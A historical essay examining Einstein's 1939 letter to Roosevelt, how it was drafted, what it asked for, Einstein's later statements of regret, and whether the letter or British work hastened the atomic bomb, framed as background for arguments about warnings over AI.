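# Einstein's regret over the 1939 letter to Roosevelt, and what it means for warnings about AI

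## What did Einstein sign in 1939, and what part did he play afterwards?

In the two-page Einstein–Szilard letter, dated 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein told President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible and hinted that Germany might be working on one. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted most of the letter, and Einstein, who was far more famous, signed it. Six years later the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Germany never came close to having one, and Einstein later called his signature a mistake, though with reservations. Some writers on artificial intelligence now cite the episode as evidence that people who warn about a dangerous technology can start or speed up the race they fear. Whether it supports their argument depends first on what Einstein signed and how much he did afterwards.

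### Fission and the fear of a German bomb

Early in 1939 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, reported that a uranium nucleus can break in two when it absorbs a neutron, an uncharged particle found inside atoms. Physicists call this fission. It releases a great deal of energy for a single atom, and Szilard realised as soon as he heard the news that it should also release neutrons. Those neutrons could split other nuclei, releasing more neutrons in a chain reaction. If every fission causes two more, then after eighty rounds over 10²⁴ nuclei are splitting at once, about as many atoms as there are in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, eighty rounds take around a millionth of a second. But many neutrons escape or are absorbed by atoms that do not split. A chain reaction therefore needs enough uranium in one place, and ordinary uranium also needs a second material mixed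 in to slow the neutrons down without absorbing too many of them.

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had been looking for such a process for years. He left Berlin in 1933, shortly after the Reichstag fire, and he recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that the idea of a chain reaction came to him that September as he crossed a London street. He assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty because that was the only way to keep it secret. On 3 March 1939, at Columbia University in New York, he and Walter Zinn showed by experiment that uranium emits neutrons when it splits.

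Before trying to raise the alarm, Leo Szilard urged Frédéric Joliot in Paris and Enrico Fermi at Columbia to keep their fission results out of print so that German physicists could not use them. Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Joliot's group published in March anyway, and the Columbia physicists followed in April.

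By the summer, German scientists could read everything the Americans knew. Germany had taken over Czechoslovakia, which had uranium mines, and a European war looked close. The refugees had no direct evidence of a German bomb project, but they knew from experience what kind of government would have the bomb if Germany built one.

### From a warning to Belgium to a letter to Roosevelt

In early July Szilard worked out that graphite might slow neutrons well enough to make a chain reaction possible. When he asked a Navy adviser for money that month, the adviser replied that the Navy had almost no way to support such research. Fermi had already given a Navy committee a cautious briefing, and nothing had come of it.

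Szilard went to Einstein because he and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian-born physicist, wanted to warn the Belgians against selling uranium to Germany. The Belgian Congo had the richest known supplies, and Einstein knew the Belgian queen. Around the middle of July, Szilard and Wigner drove to Peconic, on Long Island, where Einstein was spending the summer.

Einstein had not followed the uranium work. When Szilard explained the chain reaction, Einstein answered "Daran habe ich gar nicht gedacht" ("I never thought of that"). *One definition of brilliance* (Seliger, 2014) reprints a passage from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* in which Szilard recalls that Einstein saw the implications very quickly and was willing to take responsibility for sounding an alarm that might well prove false. Szilard thought that most scientists are afraid of making fools of themselves and that Einstein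 was not. Szilard admired Einstein and was speaking long afterwards, but if his account is accurate, Einstein knew in 1939 that the danger was uncertain and judged that he should speak anyway. This matters for how one reads his later regret.

Einstein was reluctant to write to the Belgian queen. Szilard remembered him offering to write to a Belgian cabinet minister he knew, but according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), he chose the Belgian ambassador. Wigner said they should not approach a foreign government without telling the State Department, so they planned to send the department a copy and give it two weeks to object. Einstein dictated a draft in German to Wigner.

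Szilard felt uneasy about this plan and looked for someone who understood Washington. A friend sent him to Alexander Sachs, an economist who had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal and could get in to see the president. Sachs told him to bypass the departments and offered to deliver a letter from Einstein to Roosevelt in person. The original plan was to warn Belgium, in order to keep uranium away from Germany. In the letter to Roosevelt, Einstein and Szilard dropped the warning and asked for a supply of ore for the United States.

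Edward Teller, a third Hungarian-born physicist, drove Szilard back to Peconic. The two men remembered the signing differently. Teller told the Academy of Achievement that Szilard took the letter out of his pocket and that Einstein read and signed it there, over tea, on 2 August. Szilard remembered agreeing the contents with Einstein, going home to write, and then sending him a short version and a long one, of which Einstein preferred the long. In *The “Einstein Letter”*, the historian Michael Stoff describes several drafts, including one that Szilard composed in the bath and two that followed talks with Sachs, which fits Szilard's version better. Einstein helped shape the letter as well as signing it, since he dictated the first text and chose between the last two.

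Szilard sent Sachs the letter, with a memorandum of his own, on 15 August. Germany invaded Poland two weeks later, and Sachs did not meet Roosevelt until October, by which time Szilard and his friends were considering another messenger. Sachs wanted to make the case aloud because he thought public figures were too "punch-drunk with printer's ink" to take in another document. On 11 October he gave Roosevelt his own summary, starting with power stations and medicine and ending with bombs. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about funding, according to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a US Energy Department history. Sachs came back for breakfast the next day and won him over, by Sachs's account with a story about Napoleon turning away the inventor of the steamship. Roosevelt understood that Sachs wanted to make sure "the Nazis don't blow us up", and he told his aide that this required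 action.

A week later Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*, thanked Einstein and told him he had convened a board to investigate uranium. The board was the Uranium Committee, a small body under Lyman Briggs, head of the Bureau of Standards.

### The warning and the requests

Most of the letter's first page is a forecast that carefully distinguishes degrees of certainty. Einstein (1939) told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium now seemed "almost certain" in the immediate future. It was "conceivable – though much less certain" that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs. One such bomb, carried by boat and exploded in a port, might destroy the whole port and some of the land around it, but it might well be too heavy for an aircraft. Szilard and Einstein were picturing a device built around tons of uranium, because they did not yet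 know that some tens of kilograms of the right kind would be enough.

The letter's last two sentences are about Germany. Einstein understood that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines. He suggested this might be because the son of a senior German official, von Weizsäcker, was attached to an institute in Berlin where scientists were repeating some of the American uranium work. He did not write that Germany was building a bomb, and left the president to draw his own conclusion from these two facts.

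His requests fill most of the second page. He proposed "some permanent contact" between the administration and the physicists working on chain reactions in America, and suggested that Roosevelt give the job to someone he trusted, who could act unofficially. This person would keep government departments informed and make recommendations to them, paying particular attention to securing uranium ore. He would also speed up the experiments, which the universities were paying for out of their ordinary budgets. If they needed more money, he would raise it from private donors he knew, and he might also get help from industrial laboratories with the right equipment.

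The letter did not ask Roosevelt to build a weapon, though later accounts often say it did. Time says Einstein urged the United States to "begin work on its own atomic weapons", and Stoff calls the letter "nothing less than a master plan" for the Manhattan Project, the Army programme, begun in 1942, that built the bombs. Stoff is right that Einstein's proposal involved government, university science and industry, but Einstein asked for only one unofficial go-between and some private donations, which is too little for a master plan.

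Szilard likewise recalled that he and his friends meant to ask the government for its "blessing" and then raise the money from foundations. At the Uranium Committee's first meeting, on 21 October 1939, somebody else brought up funding. When the Army's representative asked how much they needed, Szilard said about $2,000 for graphite, and perhaps $6,000 with some further experiments. By the spring of 1945 the government had spent two billion dollars, more than 300,000 times the larger figure.

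Calling the letter a pure warning would be just as misleading, because it also began a call for a programme, meaning a request that one's own side develop the dangerous technology. Einstein asked Roosevelt to obtain uranium ore for America and to speed up American experiments, and the only rival he mentioned was Germany. A pure warning would have told Roosevelt about the danger and perhaps asked him to keep Congo uranium out of German hands. The programme in view was still small, a handful of university physicists with a better supply of graphite.

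### Einstein's part after 1939

Szilard heard nothing from Washington in the months after the October meeting, and early in 1940 he went to see Einstein in Princeton. He had written a paper showing in detail how uranium and graphite could sustain a chain reaction, and he proposed to publish it unless the government asked him not to and took some action.

*Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (Elert, 1997) reproduces a letter that Einstein wrote to Sachs on 7 March 1940 for him to pass on to Roosevelt. Einstein reported that German interest in uranium had intensified since the war began, that the German government had taken over a second Berlin institute, for physics, and that the work was being done in great secrecy. He added that a paper by Szilard would be published unless it was "held up". Szilard's biographer William Lanouette says in *How Albert Einstein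 Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding* that Einstein and Szilard were, in effect, blackmailing the government. The threat was partly a bluff, because Szilard had asked the journal to delay publication when he submitted the paper. Roosevelt responded by suggesting another meeting of the Uranium Committee.

Two days before that meeting, on 25 April 1940, Einstein wrote again. He was now convinced of "the wisdom and the urgency" of letting the work proceed faster and on a larger scale, and he liked Sachs's idea for a non-profit organisation, with its own trustees, that could draw on government or private money. This letter is better evidence that Einstein pressed for a programme than the 1939 letter is. In March he had described the 1939 letter more modestly, saying that he had thought it his duty to inform the administration of a possibility.

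Einstein's influence on uranium policy ended at about this point, and the government soon excluded him from the research. Sources disagree about who made that decision, but the best-supported answer is Army Intelligence, which refused him a security clearance in July 1940, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project*. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Pioneers Albert Einstein* also names the Army. The Manhattan Project did not yet exist, so the refusal must have concerned secret work more generally. It stayed in force after the project began, and the project's scientists were ordered not to consult him.

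The Army had asked the FBI for its opinion first. A World Socialist Web Site review (2002) of a book on Einstein's FBI file quotes the bureau's answer, which advised against using him on secret matters "in view of his radical background" without a very careful investigation. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover attached a biographical sketch that called Einstein's old home in Berlin a Communist centre. Other accounts give Einstein's pacifism as the reason, but the bureau's quoted objection was to his supposed Communist ties.

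The other candidate is Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American war research and whose organisation took over the uranium work. Ptak (2010), a bookseller who writes about the history of science, says that Bush admired Einstein but would not trust him with the bomb, but he gives no date and cites no document. Some versions of the story put this in 1941. It may well be true, and it would not contradict the Army's refusal a year earlier. Bush had the power to let people in. Wellerstein shows in *Documents from Restricted Data* that Bush overrode the Navy in early 1942 when it refused to clear the physicist Arthur Compton because of petitions he had signed. The Army shut Einstein out, and Bush, at a minimum, did not reverse the decision.

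The government was still willing to use him on less sensitive problems. In February 1943 Frank Aydelotte returned a contract for war work, advised Einstein that it would be unwise to sign it, and hoped he would find a more effective way to contribute (*Frank Aydelotte to Albert Einstein, 3 Feb 1943*). By August Einstein had found such work with the Navy. He sent signed contracts to its Bureau of Ordnance, which handled weapons and explosives, and mentioned that Bush had offered him a consultant's post elsewhere (Einstein, 1943, *Letter of Albert Einstein to the Lieutenant Stephen Brunauer*). He consulted for the Navy and stayed outside the bomb project until the end of the war.

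In the spring of 1945 Szilard went to Einstein again. Germany was nearly beaten, and Szilard no longer saw a purpose for the bomb. Secrecy rules let him tell Einstein only that there was trouble ahead. On 25 March Einstein signed another letter to Roosevelt drafted by Szilard, in which he introduced Szilard and said he did not know what Szilard wanted to say. He also recalled the 1939 letter and told Roosevelt that appointing the Briggs committee had "started the Government's activity in this field". One archive prints the 1945 letter as *Einstein's Second Letter to President Roosevelt* (1945), while Elert counts it as the fourth because he includes two from 1940.

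In the memorandum that he meant to deliver with it, Szilard warned that there would be an atomic arms race with Russia, suggested delaying the bomb's use and called for international controls. Eleanor Roosevelt gave him an appointment for 8 May, but the president died on 12 April. Szilard took both papers to Harry Truman's White House, which sent him on to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Byrnes read them at his home in South Carolina and told Szilard that a show of American military might could make Russia more manageable.

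## What did Einstein later say he regretted?

Einstein lived for almost ten years after Hiroshima, and people kept asking him about the letter. "Regret" in his answers could mean two things. He might have wished he had not signed because Germany turned out to have no bomb and the United States used its own on Japan. In that case he regretted the outcome, but signing could still have been the right decision given what he knew in August 1939. Or he might have thought that he should not have signed even given what he knew then.

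### 1945 to 1947

According to the American Museum of Natural History, Einstein said "Woe is me" when he heard about Hiroshima. He was responding to the bombing and may not have been thinking of the letter. But the government's official history of the bomb, published within days of Nagasaki, gave the letter great weight, and in 1946 Time put Einstein's portrait on its cover in front of a mushroom cloud marked "E=mc²".

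An early public comment appeared in the Atlantic Monthly in November 1945, in an interview with the radio commentator Raymond Swing. Einstein said he did not consider himself "the father of the release of atomic energy" and called his part in it "quite indirect". *The Ultimate Quotable Einstein* (Calaprice, 2011) quotes him as saying that he had believed only that it was possible in theory, and that it became practical through the "accidental discovery of a chain reaction". Swing wrote the article from what Einstein told him, so the exact words may not be Einstein's. They are certainly imprecise, because Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission by accident, but Szilard had been looking for a chain reaction since 1933.

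Einstein expressed no regret in these remarks. He played down his scientific role and told Swing that atomic energy had "not created a new problem" but had made an old one, war, more urgent. He returned to that idea when he defended the letter seven years later.

Einstein's best-known expression of regret comes from a Newsweek article of 10 March 1947, "The Man Who Started It All". He told the magazine that if he had known the Germans would fail to produce an atomic bomb, he "never would have lifted a finger", as Calaprice quotes it. Lipscombe's *Einstein Feared a Nazi Atom Bomb* (2019) has "would never have lifted a finger". The American Museum of Natural History's version is "would have done nothing", and it also changes "producing" to "developing". CounterPunch's *Einstein’s Atomic Regrets* (2019) prints "never would have moved a finger" and cites Einstein's 1950 book *Out of My Later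 Years*. Calaprice cites that book for other remarks but gives only Newsweek for this one. Newsweek probably printed "lifted a finger", since Calaprice and Lipscombe both name the article and agree on almost every word.

All four versions contain the same condition. Einstein was describing what he would have done with knowledge he did not have in 1939, so he was expressing regret at how things turned out. Lipscombe introduces the remark by saying that Einstein regretted the letter, which is true but leaves out whether he thought he had decided badly. The Newsweek remark doesn't settle that question, but it does confirm that fear of a German bomb was his only reason to sign.

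Calaprice adds that Einstein "allegedly" maintained that nuclear energy would have developed in much the same way without him. If he believed this, he cannot have thought his signature caused Hiroshima. He would instead have regretted taking part, as people often do even when they think they made no difference.

That same spring Einstein defended the decision in private, if John Bunzel's memory is right. Bunzel, then a 23-year-old Princeton student, spent two hours at Einstein's house with Senator Claude Pepper after Pepper had given a talk. He published his account seventy years later in Stanford Magazine, as *My Evening with Einstein* (2017). When Pepper said that the letter had changed the outcome of the war, Einstein answered that his decision to write it "was political, not scientific". He said he had faced a personal and moral dilemma but that, in Bunzel's paraphrase, the need to stop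 the Germans had dictated the only rational choice.

If Einstein said something like this, he thought he had been right to sign the letter, given what he knew at the time. However, Bunzel was recalling the conversation seventy years later, and one detail looks wrong. He remembered Einstein saying that Szilard had convinced him the Germans were "well ahead" with a bomb of their own. But in 1939, Einstein and Szilard had only hints that Germany was interested in uranium.

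Bunzel also recalled that Einstein had approved of using the bomb against Japan as a military necessity, though he sometimes had second thoughts about it. This conflicts with a 1953 letter in which Einstein wrote that he had always condemned its use, but Bunzel may be right. In a second interview with Swing, which the Atlantic published in November 1947, Einstein said that Germany had begun the bombing of civilian centres and that the Allies "were morally justified" in responding in kind. He seems to have included the atomic bombs in this. Bunzel's recollection is closer than the 1953 letter to what Einstein said publicly in 1947, and the letter's "always" is probably too strong.

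In the same interview, eight months after the Newsweek article, Einstein said people should not forget that America had made the bomb "as a preventive measure", to head off its use by the Germans. He still defended the purpose of the work, although he knew by then that there had been no German bomb.

### His answer to a Japanese editor

Over the next few years Einstein mostly held others responsible or described his own role narrowly. In October 1948 a student newspaper in Pennsylvania asked him whether the scientists who developed the bomb were morally responsible for the destruction. He replied that the people who used the new tools were responsible, and therefore politicians were. In January 1950 he told the American pacifist A. J. Muste that his "sole contribution in this field" was the relation between mass and energy that he had established in 1905. He was talking about research, but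 the phrase is still striking because he had signed three letters about uranium for Roosevelt's attention in 1939 and 1940.

Einstein gave his fullest account in 1952. The Allied occupation of Japan had just ended, and with it the censorship of pictures of the destruction in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Katsu Hara, the editor of the magazine Kaizo, sent Einstein a list of questions. The last was why he had co-operated in producing the bomb when he knew how destructive it would be. Einstein knew the magazine well, because its publisher had brought him to Japan for a lecture tour in 1922. He replied in German, and Kaizo printed the reply in a special edition. Awesome Stories' *Albert Einstein* dates the reply to 22 September.

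This is his most reliable statement about the letter. Einstein wrote it himself, for publication, and his draft has corrections. He also approved an English version. Raab Collection's *Albert Einstein's Official Defense to the Japanese People*, a manuscript dealer's sale page, reproduces the text of a typescript that Einstein gave to the physicist Herbert Jehle in early 1953, with "Einverstanden" ("agreed") written above his signature.

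In *On My Participation In The Atom Bomb Project*, Einstein (1952) described his part as "a single act", signing a letter to Roosevelt that stressed the need for "large scale experimentation" to find out whether an atomic bomb was possible. He was well aware of the danger to all mankind if the experiments succeeded, but he signed because the Germans might be working on the same problem "with good chance of success". "I did not see any other way out," he wrote, "although I always was a convinced pacifist."

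Einstein remembered the story as simpler than it was. He pressed for the work twice more in the spring of 1940, and he asked for it to go ahead on a larger scale in April of that year, not in the letter of August 1939. He may have merged the letters in his memory. He was somewhat more involved than he admitted, though this does not change the reason he gave for his involvement.

Einstein was clear about his reason for acting. He had known the danger on both sides and had seen no alternative. He did not tell Japanese readers that he had been wrong, though they had more cause than anyone to want an apology.

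The rest of the statement is harder to reconcile with this. Einstein wrote that killing in war is "in no ways better than common murder". He argued that as long as nations prepare for war, they will feel compelled to make the most abominable weapons so as not to fall behind, so opposing any particular weapon is hopeless and only abolishing war can help. He added that nobody should let himself be forced into acting against that goal. He called this "a harsh demand", but cited Gandhi as proof that people can meet it.

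Signing the letter does not seem to meet that standard. Fear of falling behind Germany is the sort of pressure he describes, and in 1939 he gave way to it. Einstein did not draw this conclusion himself, and perhaps he thought Hitler was an exception.

His letters to Seiei Shinohara suggest that he did think so. Shinohara, a Japanese philosopher and translator, wrote to him angrily in 1953 about his role in the bomb. Einstein answered, and the two went on to exchange six letters. Shinohara had taken "convinced pacifist" to mean someone who always rejects force. In a letter that Bonhams' *A Closer Look* dates to 23 February 1953, Einstein replied that he accepted force against an enemy "unconditionally bent on destroying me and my people".

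Shinohara's widow made the correspondence public in 2005, and DW's *Einstein Ambiguous About the Bomb* (2005) quotes more of it. Einstein called the use of force against Nazi Germany "justified and necessary". In a letter of 23 June 1953, he said that he had always condemned the use of the bomb against Japan but could do nothing to prevent it. The published quotations are translations from his German, so the choice of individual words is weak evidence, but his overall position is clear enough. He still defended resisting Germany, which was his reason for signing the 1939 letter, and he condemned the United States' use of the bomb after Germany had surrendered.

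### "One great mistake"

The strongest evidence that Einstein thought he had decided wrongly is a note in the diary of Linus Pauling, an American chemist and campaigner against nuclear weapons. Pauling talked with him on 16 November 1954, five months before Einstein died, and wrote down what he had said. "I made one great mistake in my life," Einstein told him, referring to signing the letter to Roosevelt, which Pauling described as a recommendation to make atomic bombs. In the same sentence, Einstein added, "but there was some justification—the danger that the Germans would make them!" Calaprice copied these words from the diary, which is in the Pauling papers at Oregon State University.

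Many writers leave out the second half of the quotation. The Jerusalem Post's *This Week in History*, the Raab Collection and Popular Science's *Einstein’s letter to Japan about atomic bomb fails to sell at auction* all stop after the word "made". The Popular Science article also wrongly says that Einstein wrote the line in his own diary, which would make it much stronger evidence. *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* changes the phrase to "the greatest mistake" of his life. A longer version also circulated for years, and Calaprice used it in two earlier editions before she checked the diary it supposedly came from and found that it was not there.

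Even the full note needs caution, because Einstein had not recommended in 1939 that anyone make atomic bombs. Either he was now describing the letter by its result, or Pauling was summarising, in which case "mistake" could be Pauling's word too. But Pauling wrote the note at the time, which makes it much better evidence than Bunzel's recollection, and he kept the half of the sentence that was less useful to a campaigner. There is no good reason to think he invented the rest.

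Even if the wording is accurate, "mistake" could mean two things. People use the word for decisions that were foolish at the time, and also for reasonable ones that turned out badly, such as buying a house just before prices fall. Einstein's next words fit the second meaning better, because he was giving the reason he had at the time. But "some justification" is weaker than "I did not see any other way out", and he would probably have put it more firmly if he had been sure that he had decided correctly.

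Less than three months later, Einstein mentioned the letter again. Irwin Edelman, a left-wing pamphleteer, seems to have asked him for a public statement, and Einstein declined on 8 February 1955. In RR Auction's transcription of his full reply, he explained that when he "participated in the warning to President Roosevelt" it had concerned "new information about a present danger". Everyone already knew about the danger of 1955, he said, so a statement from him would have no effect. He used the earlier warning as an example of when speaking up is worthwhile, which is when the listener does not yet know of the danger, and he did not call it a mistake.

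Two other expressions of regret are often attributed to Einstein. In one, he says that if he had only known, he would have become a watchmaker. Collections of quotations usually trace this line to the New Statesman of 16 April 1965, ten years after his death. Today in Science History lists it as a misquotation and cites the quotation researcher Ralph Keyes, who concluded that "Einstein said no such thing". It may have grown out of a similar remark about becoming a plumber. In the other, he regrets helping to open a "Pandora's box". This line seems to come from a 1955 letter to the German physicist Max von Laue. If so, Einstein qualified it as he did the Newsweek remark, by saying he would have stayed out of it had he known the fear of a German bomb was unfounded.

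### Did he change his mind?

The record gives little support to the idea that Einstein slowly changed his mind about the letter between 1947 and 1954. He gave the same reason for signing it in 1947, 1952 and 1954, and in 1947 he had already said that he "never would have lifted a finger" if he had known the truth about Germany. Only the word "mistake" was new in 1954, when he called the letter his "one great mistake" in a private conversation. The following February, he calmly described it as a warning.

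Einstein's own public statements show that his view of nuclear weapons did change. In November 1947 he said that the United States must manufacture and stockpile the bomb to deter an attack. In June 1950 he told United Nations Radio that armament "is no protection against war, but leads inevitably to war". Between those statements, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb and the United States had decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that Einstein thought might make it technically possible to end all life on Earth. In 1954 he jotted on a pamphlet that A.E.C., the initials of the Atomic Energy Commission, stood for "Atomic Extermination Conspiracy".

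By the time Einstein spoke to Pauling, the consequences looked much worse to him than they had in 1947, but his reason for signing had not changed. The worse consequences are enough to explain the harsher word, without supposing that he had reexamined the evidence of 1939 and found it too weak. He did not ask in any of these statements whether he and Szilard could have found out more about the German work before they wrote to Roosevelt. Anyone trying to show that the decision itself was wrong would have to start with that question.

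## Did the letter bring the atomic bomb forward, and was Germany racing?

The events of the two years after the letter make it doubtful that it led to the bombing of Hiroshima. Writers who draw a lesson about warnings from Einstein's regret usually assume that it did, but he could regret signing the letter either way.

### The Uranium Committee

The letter's one direct result was the Uranium Committee, which first met on 21 October 1939. According to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, on 1 November its members asked the White House to pay for four tons of graphite and, if the first experiments went well, fifty tons of uranium oxide. In February 1940, six months after Einstein signed, Briggs released the first $6,000, half from the Army and half from the Navy, for Enrico Fermi's chain-reaction experiments at Columbia. Einstein wrote again in late April to ask for faster work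 on a larger scale. Two days later, the committee met for the second time and agreed to go on only in small steps.

That June Roosevelt put the committee under Vannevar Bush's new National Defense Research Committee. Bush kept Briggs as chairman, added five scientists and, in deference to the Army and Navy, barred foreign-born scientists from membership. This excluded Szilard, Wigner and Teller, who had helped bring the committee about and had attended its first meeting.

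The American effort grew beyond the famous $6,000, and Bush's organisation spent about $468,000 on uranium in its first year. But this paid for research, much of it aimed at power rather than bombs. Karl Compton, the president of MIT, complained in early 1941 that Briggs worked at "peace-time government bureau tempo". Wellerstein (2014) says in *A bomb without Einstein?* that by then Briggs's committee had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon, and had failed to convince the men who ran American science that bombs were worth trying to build. He thinks the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 if this had not changed.

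### The push from Britain

The British nearly gave up as well. Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser, put the odds against a bomb at 100,000 to 1. By February 1940 the physicist George Thomson had failed to get a chain reaction in ordinary uranium and was ready to drop the subject.

Two refugees in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, changed his mind. The British classed them as enemy aliens and kept them out of secret work on radar, which left them free to think about uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the lighter form, uranium-235, which splits most easily. Frisch wondered how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need.

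Frisch and Peierls's calculation is short. A neutron in pure uranium-235 travels an average distance ℓ = 1/(nσ) before it splits a nucleus, where n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and σ is the target area of each nucleus. In a small sphere, too many neutrons escape through the surface to sustain a chain reaction. They estimated that the reaction could sustain itself once the radius reached about 0.8ℓ. Using a published value for σ, they got a radius of roughly two centimetres and a mass of about a pound.

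The published value was almost ten times too high, and the true critical mass of a bare sphere is about fifty kilograms. But the error did not affect their main conclusion, because an aircraft can carry fifty kilograms of uranium. Einstein and Szilard had been thinking of a bomb with tons of uranium, carried by ship. Peierls later said that any competent nuclear physicist would have got similar answers and that the only unusual thing he and Frisch did was ask the questions.

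The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) also made a case for building the weapon. Frisch and Peierls had no information that anyone else had thought of it, but since the theory was in print they found it "quite conceivable" that Germany was working on it. They argued that no shelter would protect people from such a bomb, so the best reply was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They expected separating the uranium to take at least several months, so Britain could not safely wait until it knew that Germany had a bomb. To find out more, they suggested watching what Germany did with the Czech uranium mines and tracing Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented what they considered the best separation method. They called for a programme much more openly than Einstein had, and do not seem to have known about his letter.

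The government responded by setting up the MAUD Committee, whose members began "with more skepticism than belief" but had changed their minds by July 1941. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant costing about £5 million could make enough for three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. Almost two years after Einstein signed the letter, the committee also noted that the Americans were putting most of their effort into producing energy rather than building a bomb.

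Bush received a draft of the report that month, a few days after an American review had disappointed him. The government historian F. G. Gosling, in *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb* (1999), treats its arrival as the turning point in the American effort. The draft gave Bush a specific plan from scientists whom he and Roosevelt trusted.

In August Mark Oliphant, the Australian physicist who had brought Frisch and Peierls's work to official notice, flew to the United States and found that Briggs had locked the British papers in a safe without showing them to the whole committee. Oliphant then bluntly told leading American scientists, including Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, that a bomb was possible and that Britain could not afford to build it alone. Wellerstein credits him with getting Bush's attention. But Bush had already seen the draft, so Oliphant probably mattered more by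 persuading other physicists, who then pressed Bush to act.

Historians give two dates for Roosevelt's approval because he approved different things on each. On 9 October 1941 he told Bush in person to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, but not to go beyond research and development without coming back to him. Bush sent him a further report in November, which Roosevelt returned with a handwritten "OK" on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* calls this second approval tentative, and Roosevelt did not approve a full production programme under the Army until 17 June 1942. That decision, which followed from the British report, turned the research into the Manhattan Project almost three years after the letter.

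### Would the bomb have come anyway?

Wellerstein concludes that without the letter the United States might well have had the bomb at about the same time. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and somebody might have started a committee like the one the letter prompted. Even if nobody had, it isn't clear that the Manhattan Project needed one. Wellerstein cautions that nobody can change one thing in the past and know what would have followed.

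Wellerstein also explains why the letter became so famous. People enjoy the story of a genius whose equation predicted the bomb forty years in advance. The government encouraged the story by inserting the letter into many early copies of its official history of the project, since few people would feel able to disagree if a well-known pacifist had thought the bomb necessary. Wellerstein adds that the story suited Einstein because it increased his influence.

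The letter may still have helped bring the bomb forward. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) has an introduction called "The Einstein Letter" and treats Roosevelt's approval of uranium research in October 1939 as the first of many decisions that led to the bomb. The committee gave physicists an official body to deal with, which Bush took over in 1940. It also helped to pay for the graphite experiments at Columbia. These led to Fermi's first working reactor, in Chicago in December 1942, and then to the large reactors that made plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. The British had chosen uranium-235 over plutonium, so this part of the project owed less to them.

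Szilard had expected to raise the first few thousand dollars from foundations, and he might have managed it. The committee also delayed the work when Briggs locked away the British papers. If the letter changed the date of the bomb, it was probably by months, and it could have made it earlier or later.

Even a delay of a few months could have mattered. The Army tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, Japan surrendered a month later, and American forces were due to invade in November. If the bomb had been half a year late, the war might have ended without it. So if the bomb would have come at "about the same time" without the letter, the letter didn't create nuclear weapons, but it could still have contributed to the bombing of Hiroshima.

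In *The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report* (2022), Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, makes the much larger claim that scientists in general brought nuclear weapons forward "by perhaps a decade" through their advocacy and their work on the Manhattan Project. He calls the project a "sprint", a crash programme that cost about 0.4 per cent of US GDP in its peak year. He doubts that the government would have started one if scientists had not asked for it and volunteered to join, and he thinks the cost would have been harder to justify after the war. The Soviet Union tested a bomb only four years after the United States, which he attributes to its spies in the Manhattan Project. He suggests that countries might have had a better chance of agreeing to control the bomb if nobody had built one until after Stalin's death in 1953.

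Belfield presents a decade's delay as plausible but does not calculate it. That looks high, because the United States later paid for a large missile programme and the Apollo moon landings in peacetime, and he counts both as sprints. Rivalry with the Soviet Union would probably have produced a bomb programme by the early 1950s, so a delay of several years is easier to defend.

Wellerstein and Belfield can both be right, because Wellerstein imagines history without the letter but with Frisch, Peierls and Oliphant still doing what they did, while Belfield imagines it without any of the scientists' advocacy or labour. When several people raise the same alarm, each may make little difference even though together they make a large one. The British work, which did most to persuade the Americans to act, also began with fear of Germany.

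The MAUD Committee also gave a reason to build the bomb that did not depend on fear of Germany. It wrote that the effort would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon. That reason applies to any rival, so it would have held even with proof that Germany had no bomb program.

### What Germany was doing

Germany's uranium programme started before the letter reached Roosevelt. In April 1939 the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and a colleague wrote to the German War Ministry about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. By the end of September the Army had taken charge of the research and brought in Werner Heisenberg, the country's most eminent physicist. Sachs did not take the letter to Roosevelt until 11 October. The Germans were therefore not reacting to the Americans, and Einstein was right to suspect that scientists in Berlin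 were working on uranium.

Historians still disagree about whether the Germans were after a bomb or only a reactor, whether the scientists helped or obstructed the work, and whether Heisenberg understood how a bomb would function (Kant 2002, *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*). Heisenberg reported to the military on uranium in 1939 and 1940. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present to the German Military* (Meyer and Schwarz 2015) examines that report and, as its title indicates, finds no theory of a bomb in it.

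Germany's actions are less in doubt. In June 1942 Heisenberg and other physicists met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and Germany decided against an industrial programme to build a bomb. Belfield gives three reasons. Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The materials and workers were needed for other weapons. And Heisenberg could not guarantee that a chain reaction would not set fire to the atmosphere. The third reason comes largely from Speer's memoirs, but the first two are enough to explain the decision. German research continued on a small scale, but after Roosevelt approved full production that same month, only the Allies were racing to build a bomb.

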